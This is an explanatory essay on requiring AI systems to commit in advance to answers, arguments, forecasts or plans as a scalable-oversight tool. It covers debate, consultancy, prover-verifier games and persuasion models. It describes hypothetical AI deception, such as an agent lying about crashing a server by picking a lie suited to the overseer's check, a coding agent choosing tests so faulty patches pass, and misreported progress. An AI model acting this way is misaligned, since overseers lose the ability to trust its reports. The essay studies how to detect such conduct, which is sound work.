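# Requiring an AI to commit in advance: when it improves oversight and when it backfires

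## What it means to make an AI commit in advance

A precommitment requirement is a rule that an AI must fix a statement before some stated event, with a consequence if it later departs from that statement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a game with such a rule, in which two AIs can see a picture of a handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, cannot. Suppose the digit is a 4. One AI says it is a 4, and the other lies and says it is a 9. They then take turns uncovering single pixels, and the judge chooses between the two labels using only those pixels. The liar has to pick its 9 before knowing which pixels its opponent will uncover, and it cannot switch to a 7 partway through, so the 9 has to stay plausible whatever the opponent uncovers. The paper compares this game with a version in which the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit,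 so the liar can aim for whichever one suits the pixels uncovered so far.

The overseer is the person or weaker model that decides whether to trust or reward an AI's output. In a debate, the overseer is called the judge. The check is whatever the overseer later compares with the commitment. In the digit game, the check is a handful of pixels. In other settings, it may be a question, an outcome or an action.

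### Overseers who cannot redo the work

The game would be unnecessary if the judge could see the whole picture. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human can do with them. A human can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and an AI can learn these by imitation. A human cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. In a third group, a human can neither produce a good answer nor tell it from a bad one. One of their examples is a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics unfamiliar to the judge. One AI says that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake, and another replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem.

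The difficulty affects training as well as trust. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human feedback accurate when the AI is more capable than the people rating it.

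In debate, one such method, two equally capable AIs receive a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they treat that claim as something to test in each setting. They compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

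In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues tested a version with people in both roles, using questions about science-fiction stories that the consultant had read and the judge had not. The consultant had to defend one of two answers, and that answer was correct half the time. The consultant could quote up to 500 characters verbatim each turn from stories that averaged about 27,700 characters, and the judge decided when to stop.

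In both protocols, it matters who picks the answer the AI defends. The experimenter picks it in an assigned role, and the AI picks it in an open role. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider open roles closer to how developers would use these protocols in training. An assigned answer is also fixed from the start, but it gives no information about which answer the AI would have chosen.

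Cross-examination is an addition to debate for cases where a debater's words can have two meanings. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this by saying that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Each sub-claim is true if its interval includes 5, but 5 can't be counted twice. The debater can defend itself by placing 5 in whichever interval the opponent attacks. Under cross-examination, the opponent asks what "between" means to a copy of the debater that has seen nothing said after the original statement, so the copy can't adapt its answer to the attack. If the debater then uses the other meaning, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

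A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. On hard problems, the model relies on this text to reach the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, has to pass any long enough series of reasoning steps through the text, which acts as working memory. An overseer or an automated monitor can therefore read the text for signs of error or bad intent. The text is still an incomplete record, because some of the reasoning can stay in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

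### Four things an AI can commit to

The simplest thing an AI can commit to is an answer. Irving and colleagues imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice then has to defend Alaska, for instance by pointing out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.

Committing to an argument means committing to the reasons as well as the conclusion. Irving and colleagues show how this could work for counting primes. Asked how many primes are below 100, the AI has to give both the total (25) and the number below 50 (15). If it lies about the total, it must also be wrong about at least one half of the range. The opponent points to that half, the AI has to split it in the same way, and this repeats until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

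A sealed forecast is a prediction that the overseer records where nobody can alter it, then scores once the outcome is known. For example, an AI might give a bill a 70% chance of passing by the end of the year. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability each judge had put on the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Without the penalty, the same rule would give the AI's forecast −0.51 if the bill passed and −1.74 if it didn't. Such a rule is useful because a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

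A plan is a statement about what the AI itself will do. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a procedure for agents, meaning models that take actions through software tools. The agent first identifies its intended action. It then retrieves the rules that apply, from global to situation-specific, and reasons about whether they permit the action. Depending on the result, it acts and logs its reasoning, revises its intention, or escalates the case. An overseer with the log could later compare the action with the declared intention. A mismatch is harder to interpret with a plan than with a forecast, since the agent may have dropped the plan to evade the overseer or because the plan turned out to be bad.

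### The choices in a requirement

A requirement to "commit in advance" can be applied only once its designer has decided what the AI must commit to, before which event, how specific the commitment must be, who can see it, whether the AI may revise it, and what happens if the AI departs from it.

In the digit game, the AI commits only to a label and can still choose its pixels. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) describes a more recent design that fixes much more in advance. Before several AIs discuss how to answer a user's query, a separate module reads the query and the documents retrieved for it. The module sorts the documents into safe guidance, hazardous instructions, necessary precautions and irrelevant material. It then writes a decision that sets a baseline policy, lists the evidence to reject and specifies constraints on the response.

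That module never sees the discussion, so pressure from the other AIs cannot change its decision. The event that the commitment must precede should be the moment when the AI would learn something it could tailor its statement to. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the event was seeing the opponent's opening, so both sides wrote their openings at the same time. A deadline that falls after the AI has learned what the check will be does very little, because the AI can commit to whatever passes.

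Who can see a commitment depends on who has to use it. A debater's opponent has to see a claim to attack it, but a forecast may have to stay hidden, since people who read it might act on it and change the outcome. Cryptography can hide a statement and still bind its author. The forecaster joins the forecast to a random string, runs the two through a one-way function and publishes only the result. Nobody can work back from the result to the forecast, and the forecaster cannot in practice find a different forecast that would produce the same result. Timing can also reveal information. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues held back each speech until both sides had submitted theirs.

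A vague commitment is compatible with so many outcomes or readings that few checks could contradict it. For example, saying that a digit has a curve in it is vaguer than labeling it a 9, because the statement fits a 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 9, and hardly any pixel could be evidence against it. But demanding more detail also gives the AI more chances to be wrong about things the overseer does not care about.

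An AI that departs from its commitment can lose outright. If Alice answers Alaska, Bob replies Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first answer. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue, but they have in mind AIs already trained to open with their best case. They would also have the judge punish a misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then leaves the original question open. Milder penalties include a lower reward or a block on the action. Reputation can also deter breaches under conditions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. The parties must deal with each other repeatedly, and a good reputation must be worth more than the gain from any single breach. An AI has no reputation to lose unless the overseer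 keeps a record across tasks and something depends on that record.

The last element is the revision rule, which states when the AI may change a commitment, what it must disclose and what consequences follow. In *The problem of retraction in critical discussion*, Krabbe (2001) asks a similar question about human discussion: whether a speaker may retract a given commitment and, if so, with what consequences. His answer depends on the type of dialogue and the type of commitment. Retracting an assertion, for example, differs from retracting a mere concession. He also favours different rules for different parts of the same discussion. Designs for AI vary too. The module in *When Debate Amplifies Risk* produces a final decision, while the agent in *Think Before You Act* can revise its intended action and go through the rules again.

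### Cheap talk and early internal decisions

Two other things are also called commitment. One is a statement with no consequence attached. Suppose a landowner wants a neighbour's plot and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant next to it unless the neighbour sells. The plant would hurt the landowner too, so the neighbour can ignore the threat, which game theorists would call cheap talk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the landowner then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if the landowner's lot doubles in size. The wording of the threat hasn't changed, but the landowner can no longer back down if the neighbour refuses to sell.

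An agent that writes "I will only edit the test files" has not made a commitment unless someone compares its edits with that sentence and a mismatch has consequences. Similarly, a model that reasons its way to one answer in its chain of thought and then gives another has broken no commitment unless an overseer had set a rule connecting the two.

The landowner restricts their own options, whereas under a precommitment requirement the overseer restricts the AI's. The encyclopedia describes a closer case, in which two poachers plan to catch an antelope. One will drive it towards the other, who waits with the truck and could easily leave with the whole animal. So the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that the other can't switch off. This also benefits the poacher with the truck, because without the alarm the first couldn't trust a promise to share, and there would be no hunt. An honest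 AI might benefit similarly from a requirement if the overseer could not otherwise tell it from a dishonest one.

"Commitment" can also mean an early internal decision, which is an answer or action that researchers can read from a model's activations before its written reasoning reaches it. The terms are easy to confuse because *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has determined before it writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies early decisions about whether to call a tool, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studies final answers that researchers can decode before the text reveals them. Nobody required the model to make any of these decisions, and it faces no penalty for abandoning one.

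A required commitment and an early internal decision can also differ in content. A model's activations may already favour one answer when it states another, or the overseer may demand an answer before the activations favour any. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four things an observer might be able to see: the internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version of that text, and the explanation shown to a user. They argue that evidence about one need not carry over to the others. An early internal decision is part of the internal computation, and a required commitment is stated in text. An overseer who makes a model state its answer first can hold the model to that answer, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the activations already favoured it.

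## Deciding whether a commitment will help

A precommitment requirement works by making a dishonest AI choose its lie before it sees the check, so the lie may fail. Without the requirement, the AI can see the check first and choose a lie that passes it.

Suppose an AI agent has crashed a company's server by deleting the wrong file and wants to blame something else. It could claim that the disk was full or that the network failed. Its overseer only has time to read one of two logs, the disk log or the network log. Each log would disprove a false story about its own component but contains nothing about the other. If the agent learns which log the overseer has opened, it blames the other component and is never caught. If it has to name a cause before the overseer chooses a log by tossing a coin, it is caught half the time.

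More generally, let v(l, c) be 1 if lie l survives check c and 0 if it doesn't. A liar that sees the check first survives with probability E_c[max_l v(l, c)], because it can choose the best lie for each check. A liar that commits before seeing the check survives with probability max_l E_c[v(l, c)], because it has to use one lie against all of them. Committing lowers the liar's chances unless a single lie survives every check that any of the lies would survive, in which case they stay the same.

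This is also why a commitment adds nothing once the agent knows which check it faces. If it knows that the overseer has opened the network log, only one check is possible, the two formulas give the same number, and the agent can safely commit to blaming the disk. Partial knowledge also helps a lying agent. If it knows that the overseer opens the network log 80% of the time, it can blame the disk and escape detection 80% of the time. The overseer can announce in advance that it will choose the check by coin toss, as long as the agent commits before the coin lands.

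### The break-even share of dishonest agents

Requiring an agent to answer first can make honest agents less accurate. Suppose an honest agent investigating the crash names the right cause 70% of the time from what it already knows, and 90% of the time after seeing the log that the overseer opened. Making it answer first loses 20 correct answers in every 100, while making a dishonest agent answer first exposes 50 lies in every 100. If an exposed lie and a lost correct answer count equally, and s is the share of agents that are dishonest, the gains and losses are equal when 0.5s = 0.2(1 − s), which gives s = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The requirement helps overall when the share of dishonest agents is higher than that.

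These numbers are only illustrative, and the break-even share is very sensitive to them. If d is the fall in a lie's chance of going undetected, h is the fall in honest accuracy, and w is the number of correct answers that an exposed lie is worth, the break-even share is h/(wd + h).

| Change to the example | Lies exposed per 100 dishonest agents | Correct answers lost per 100 honest agents | Break-even share |
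|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Five lies and five equally likely checks, with each lie surviving one check | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| One lie survives nine checks out of ten | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| The agent learns the check in advance half the time | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| The log raises honest accuracy only from 70% to 75% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| The log raises honest accuracy from 50% to 90% | 50 | 40 | 44% |
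| An exposed lie is worth ten correct answers | 50 | 20 | 4% |

The value of an exposed lie probably matters most in practice. An overseer looking for sabotage in a power grid's control software might require commitment even if very few agents are dishonest, but would prefer the extra accuracy for restaurant recommendations. The deadline also matters. If the agent has to answer after learning which log the overseer will read but before seeing its contents, no lies are exposed and honest agents still lose their 20 correct answers.

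The table leaves out false alarms. Honest agents who answer early are wrong 30% of the time, and the check may expose their mistakes too. Suppose 30 agents in 100 are dishonest and the check exposes half of all false statements, whoever makes them. It then exposes 15 lies and about 10 honest mistakes, so roughly four in ten failed checks come from honest agents. If an overseer punishes every failure as a lie, the requirement does considerably more harm than the table shows.

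### Repeated checks on a fixed statement

A liar with a 50% chance of passing one check is much less likely to pass several independent ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who reviews an AI's claim by asking for details while the claim stays fixed. In one example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before the dialogue begins and then randomly picks which ones to check, so nothing the AI says can influence the choice.

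How much this helps depends on the strength of each check. If a schedule breaks one requirement out of 20, checking one at random misses the violation 95% of the time, and the organiser might as well check all 20. Some checks are far stronger, such as a standard randomised test for matrix multiplication, which misses a wrong product at most half the time.

Reviewers also make mistakes when they carry out a check. If a reviewer does it correctly with probability c, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability at most q, then a false claim passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With c = 0.95 and q = 0.5, that limit is 52.5% for one round and 4% for five, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound holds however the AI adapts its answers. But a reviewer's mistake can also make a true claim fail. Even if the AI answers every question adequately, a true claim is guaranteed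 only a 77% chance of surviving five rounds. With ten rounds, the limit for a false claim falls to 0.2%, and the guaranteed chance for a true one falls to 60%.

### What cheap talk can and cannot convey

The cases so far assume an AI that is either honest or determined to deceive. Economists usually ask how much one party can believe another whose interests differ from its own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know, and whose message has no direct effect on either party's payoff. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

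*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives an example. A sender sees a number, which is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and sends a report to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, but the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because 1/4 is only 1/16 away from the choice it wants, while 0 is 3/16 away. The receiver therefore can't trust exact reports, although for some prior beliefs the sender can still credibly report which half of the range the number is in. An AI is in a similar position to the sender if it reports how much of a task it has finished and is rewarded slightly more when the figure looks higher.

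When the interests of sender and receiver coincide, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. A precommitment requirement would then add only the drawbacks of answering early. When their interests are directly opposed, cheap talk is worthless to the receiver. Wolitzky describes a case in between, in which a seller with two goods wants to sell one and doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI that only wants its work accepted might likewise rank two of its drafts honestly, even if its praise for either is uninformative.

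### Who should commit first

The landowner who signed the sewage contract gained by giving up an option. The economist Thomas Schelling made such moves central to the study of bargaining. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a Stackelberg game as one in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The leader picks the strategy that does best given the follower's response. Leading can be an advantage, so it isn't obvious that an overseer should want the AI to go first.

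*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes different orders of play mathematically. A weak verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and a stronger prover, whose goal is always to get a "yes", sends it messages. The paper looks for verifiers that are complete, meaning some prover can get a "yes" whenever "yes" is correct, and sound, meaning no prover can get a "yes" when it isn't.

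If the prover commits to its strategy first, the verifier can learn to interpret any pattern in its messages, so the prover's best strategy is to send uninformative ones. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium is complete and sound. The timing matters because a verifier that knew the question could commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, before seeing the question, good equilibria exist, but so do bad ones, including one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

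They also trained neural networks to play the game. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there and reject the claim if it found none. Verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to fool.

Later work extends the mathematical result. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a version with separate helpful and sneaky provers, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) covers cases in which the solution the prover must present may be wrong. The original proof assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound strategy available, so it doesn't apply when the overseer is too weak to check the claim by any method.

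Putting the verifier first is compatible with a precommitment requirement because the two involve different kinds of commitment. In these games, a player commits to a strategy, which is a rule covering every question that might come up, whereas a precommitment requirement has the AI commit to one statement about one question. An overseer can therefore announce its rule before the AI answers and carry out the check afterward. In the server example, the overseer announces that it will toss a coin to choose between the logs, the agent names a cause, and then the overseer tosses the coin.

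### When a commitment serves the AI

An AI can also commit to a reporting policy before it knows the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the overseer may gain nothing from this. Such a policy can still seem like a stronger safeguard than committing to a single answer, because the AI gives up the ability to distort bad news.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the result fully and honestly. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor chose and why.

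If the investigation revealed everything, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise that rate with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees such a result puts the probability of guilt at 50%, which makes the two verdicts equally attractive. In the model, the judge is assumed to convict in that case. The conviction rate is therefore 60%, and half of those convicted are innocent.

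The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, by convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone without an investigation would also have been right in 70 cases. If the prosecutor could only assert that defendants were guilty, the judge would ignore the assertion and acquit them all. The prosecutor's commitment therefore raises the number of convictions from zero to 60 without making the judge more accurate, so the prosecutor gets the entire gain.

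The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent that chooses its own tests. Suppose 30% of its patches are sound, and a reviewer accepts any patch that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The agent could commit to a test suite that passes every sound patch and three in seven faulty ones. It would report every result truthfully, but the reviewer would accept 60% of its patches, and half of those would be faulty. The overseer avoids this by choosing the tests or setting a minimum standard for how well they separate sound patches from faulty ones.

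An overseer can't detect the problem from acceptance rates either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a newcomer who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all maximised convictions, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If their investigations revealed everything, 40% were guilty. An overseer would need an independent audit of past cases to learn which of these situations an AI's record reflects.

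Easier checking can also make a sender less forthcoming. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender commits to a policy for informing a large audience, whose members can make an effort to verify what they hear. When verification gets easier, the sender's best policy becomes less informative, because more people check messages that push beliefs to an extreme. The usual result for a single receiver is the opposite, so this finding is more relevant to a model addressing millions of users than to one overseer reviewing one agent.

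### Evidence from police interviews

Police interviewers have a similar choice. They can show a suspect the evidence and ask for an explanation, or ask for the suspect's account first. The interviewing technique called Strategic Use of Evidence takes the second approach. The interviewer asks for an open-ended account, then asks questions that bear on the evidence without revealing it, and discloses the evidence late or in steps.

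*Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect whom security cameras filmed in a shopping mall where a shop was robbed. A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the footage tends to leave the mall out of their story, which then contradicts the evidence. Once they realise the interviewer may have footage, they often admit to having been in the mall but not in the shop, which also contradicts their earlier story. A suspect who had seen the footage at the start could have given the innocent explanation straight away.

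Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees interview 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees who had learned to use the evidence strategically judged 85.4% of cases correctly, compared with 56.1% for those who hadn't. The training covered more than when to disclose the evidence, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of getting the suspect's account first.

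Later studies vary the timing directly. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) finds that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when the interviewer discloses it late or gradually rather than early. It also warns that the smaller studies may be inflating some of the effects. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, put the pooled effect for the technique at 1.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43) in one meta-analysis and 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25) in a later one. They consider the technique the most promising method that relies on human interviewers.

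Effects of this size are large for psychology but still allow many errors. If the average scores of guilty and innocent suspects differed by 1.06 standard deviations, and both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 70% of people correctly. A gap of 1.72 would raise this to about 80%. Brennen and Magnussen note that innocent suspects contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction should lead to further investigation and not directly to a conclusion of guilt.

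Catching more contradictions also doesn't necessarily mean learning more about what happened. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) asked 101 people to play a suspect guilty of theft and convince an interviewer over video that they were innocent. Disclosing the evidence late produced more contradictions, both with the evidence and within the suspects' own stories, but no more new information about the theft. Since every participant played a guilty suspect, the experiment could not measure false alarms.

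*Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) presents a theoretical model that helps explain when asking first helps. A suspect knows roughly how strong the evidence could be, makes a claim, and is penalized if the evidence disproves it. Innocent suspects tell the truth. Guilty suspects who expect strong evidence may confess, while those who expect weaker evidence lie. Questioning improves on the evidence alone only if some guilty suspects confess, and it would reveal nothing if the evidence could never disprove a lie. In this model, the evidence bears directly on guilt. But in the server example, neither log shows who deleted the file, so exposing a lie is useful to the overseer even if no agent ever confesses.

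These studies are a better guide to the direction of an effect in AI than to its size. The interviewer needs a reliable fact from an independent source, which the overseer of a more capable AI often lacks. Few suspects get much practice at being interviewed this way, but a developer may put a model through the same procedure thousands of times in training, which reinforces whatever answers pass the check. A model that learns to expect hidden evidence could keep its account vague. A model may also misreport what it did without intending to deceive. Even for interviews with people, *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025) advises against applying laboratory protocols mechanically, because real interviews are less predictable.

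Withholding evidence also disadvantages honest suspects. Sukumar reports in *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* that lawyers object that these tactics prevent them from advising their clients effectively. An honest AI that has to answer before seeing a relevant log is in much the same position as a client whose lawyer hasn't seen the file.

### When a requirement should help

The argument so far gives six conditions, each of which an experiment could test.

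- The AI cannot predict the check when it commits. If researchers tell some AIs the check in advance, the benefit should disappear for those AIs, and if they make the check partly predictable, it should shrink.
- Different checks expose different lies. The benefit should be largest when an uncommitted liar has many lies to choose from, as in the version of the digit game where any wrong digit wins. Where the experimenter assigns the AI one wrong answer to defend, making it commit to that answer should change nothing, because it had no other lie to switch to.
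- The overseer can carry out the check, and a false statement has a reasonable chance of failing it. With an overseer who cannot recognise a failure, even a very early commitment should have no effect.
- Honest AIs lose little by answering early. This can be measured by comparing their accuracy before and after they see the new evidence. If the loss across all honest AIs outweighs the value of the extra lies exposed, the requirement should make oversight worse.
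- The overseer decides what the AI must report and in how much detail. If the AI decides, it may win acceptance more often while the overseer's decisions become no more accurate.
- A failed check costs the AI something. A higher penalty should make some dishonest AIs admit the truth instead of lying. If it also makes honest AIs refuse to answer, the penalty is too high for the number of honest mistakes that the check exposes.

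## Fixing answers and arguments in a debate

Irving and colleagues ran the digit game with and without a commitment on the same kind of images, so it directly measures what a commitment adds to a debate. Later experiments with language vary who picks a debater's answer and who speaks first. Those described below don't repeat the original comparison, so the case for commitment in debates still depends heavily on results from handwritten digits.

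### The digit experiment

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from a few of its inked pixels chosen at random. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They then kept the judge fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would have meant giving it the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

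The debaters needed no training because an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search chose their moves. On each turn, it explored 10,000 possible continuations, used the judge to score how each would end, and uncovered the most promising pixel. Each debater uncovered two pixels in the short game and three in the long one. Because the search used the actual judge, the experiment approximates debaters who know exactly what will persuade it.

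With commitment, the judge compares only the two claimed digits, and the honest debater wins if the true digit scores higher than the false one. To give the liar the best choice of lie, the researchers played nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. Without commitment, the judge picks from all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar.

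Taking the liar's best result out of nine exaggerates its chances if the search sometimes plays badly. If the honest debater blundered in 5% of the games it should win, the liar would win at least one of its nine games on 37% of images. The researchers reduced this effect by playing each lie three times and averaging the results. Without that, the honest debater's average win rate with commitment would have been 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four pixels, and 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six.

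| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins without commitment | Honest wins with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment therefore cut the liar's average success rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

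The improvement comes from the debaters knowing the lie when they choose their pixels, not from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. For any given set of pixels, the true digit outscores all nine wrong ones exactly when it outscores each of them separately. So if the debaters had to uncover the same pixels whatever the lie was, the two versions would give the same result.

Suppose the digit is a 4. Without commitment, the honest debater's three pixels have to make every wrong digit look unlikely, because the liar can wait until near the end and pick whichever still looks plausible. If the liar has committed to a 9, the honest debater can spend all three pixels on places where this 4 has ink and a 9 usually doesn't. Formally, commitment lets the honest debater use a different strategy for each lie, instead of needing one that beats them all. This effect is stronger than in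 the server example, where a coin toss picked the log, because here an opponent who knows the lie chooses what to check.

Commitment also made the order of play matter less. Moving second is an advantage in both versions, because the second player can ignore the first player's move and use any winning strategy the first player had. With six pixels, the honest debater won 14.1 percentage points more often moving second than moving first without commitment, but only 3.0 points more often with it. With four pixels, commitment reduced the gap from 17.4 points to 2.9. This is probably because an uncommitted liar who moves last can use the final pixel to settle which lie it is telling.

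The lies that still worked with six pixels were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because debaters could uncover only inked pixels, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by uncovering a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Making a debater commit to a lie in advance is of little use if the opponent can't show the judge the evidence against it.

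### What pixels can't show about language

A digit label has one meaning, and a debater can't misdescribe a pixel, but most questions in language lack both properties. A debater that has committed to an answer can still shift the meaning of its words, which is the problem cross-examination addresses. It can also use arguments the judge can't follow.

Both problems appear in 24 debates that Kenton and colleagues examined because their strongest judge had got them wrong. Twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer. The other twelve were logic puzzles. In eleven of them the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Debaters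 using language can't look up how the judge will react to an argument, as a debater in the digit game can with a pixel.

Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which two people see a photograph and debate whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater can reveal one pixel during the debate. Suppose it shows a cat. The honest debater draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that, so they say the picture shows a dog in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of such a thin rectangle. Each answer commits the liar to another claim about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and the honest debater reveals it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once people knew how to play,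 but they only played it informally. The game also depends on having a pixel that can settle the disagreement, and many disputes have nothing comparable.

Debate rules also determine how much of an argument a debater must defend. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule keeps debates short, but it disadvantages a case built from several pieces of weak evidence, since an opponent can attack any one of them. The suggested remedy is for debaters to state how confident they are in each point. If a debater says that an eyewitness is probably reliable, the opponent then has to show that the debater was overconfident, not just that the eyewitness might be mistaken.

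### Assigned and open roles

In the digit game, the researchers decided who would lie, but the liar could pick any lie. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied what changes when an AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, using models that are now old. Gemini 1.5 Pro filled the debater and consultant roles, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as judges. They used nine sets of questions and reduced the choices for each question to one right and one wrong answer.

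When debaters and consultants were assigned an answer to defend, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy protocol to beat. Debate was clearly better than a judge answering alone only when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge.

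For the open-role results, the researchers asked the model each question directly, then reused the assigned-role transcripts in which it had been assigned the answer it gave. In open debate, the other debater defended the opposite answer. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

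In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. The judge's accuracy was therefore high when the consultant had chosen correctly and low when it hadn't. In open debate, the judge was slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the AI had chosen correctly, and much more accurate when it hadn't. Which protocol is more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 88% of the time, debate is more accurate overall only if it gains more than 7 percentage points on wrong answers for every point it loses on right ones.

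| Type of question | Own answer right | Own answer wrong | Gain needed on wrong answers per point lost on right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with an article hidden from the judge | 88% | 12% | 7.3 points |
| Text, with nothing hidden | 84% | 16% | 5.3 points |
| Text and images | 71% | 29% | 2.4 points |

Open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy than open debate on the questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the two protocols were about equal with the strongest judge, and consultancy was more accurate with the weaker judges. But overall accuracy can be a poor guide for training, because training reinforces any wrong answers that the judge accepts, and judges accept fewer of them in open debate.

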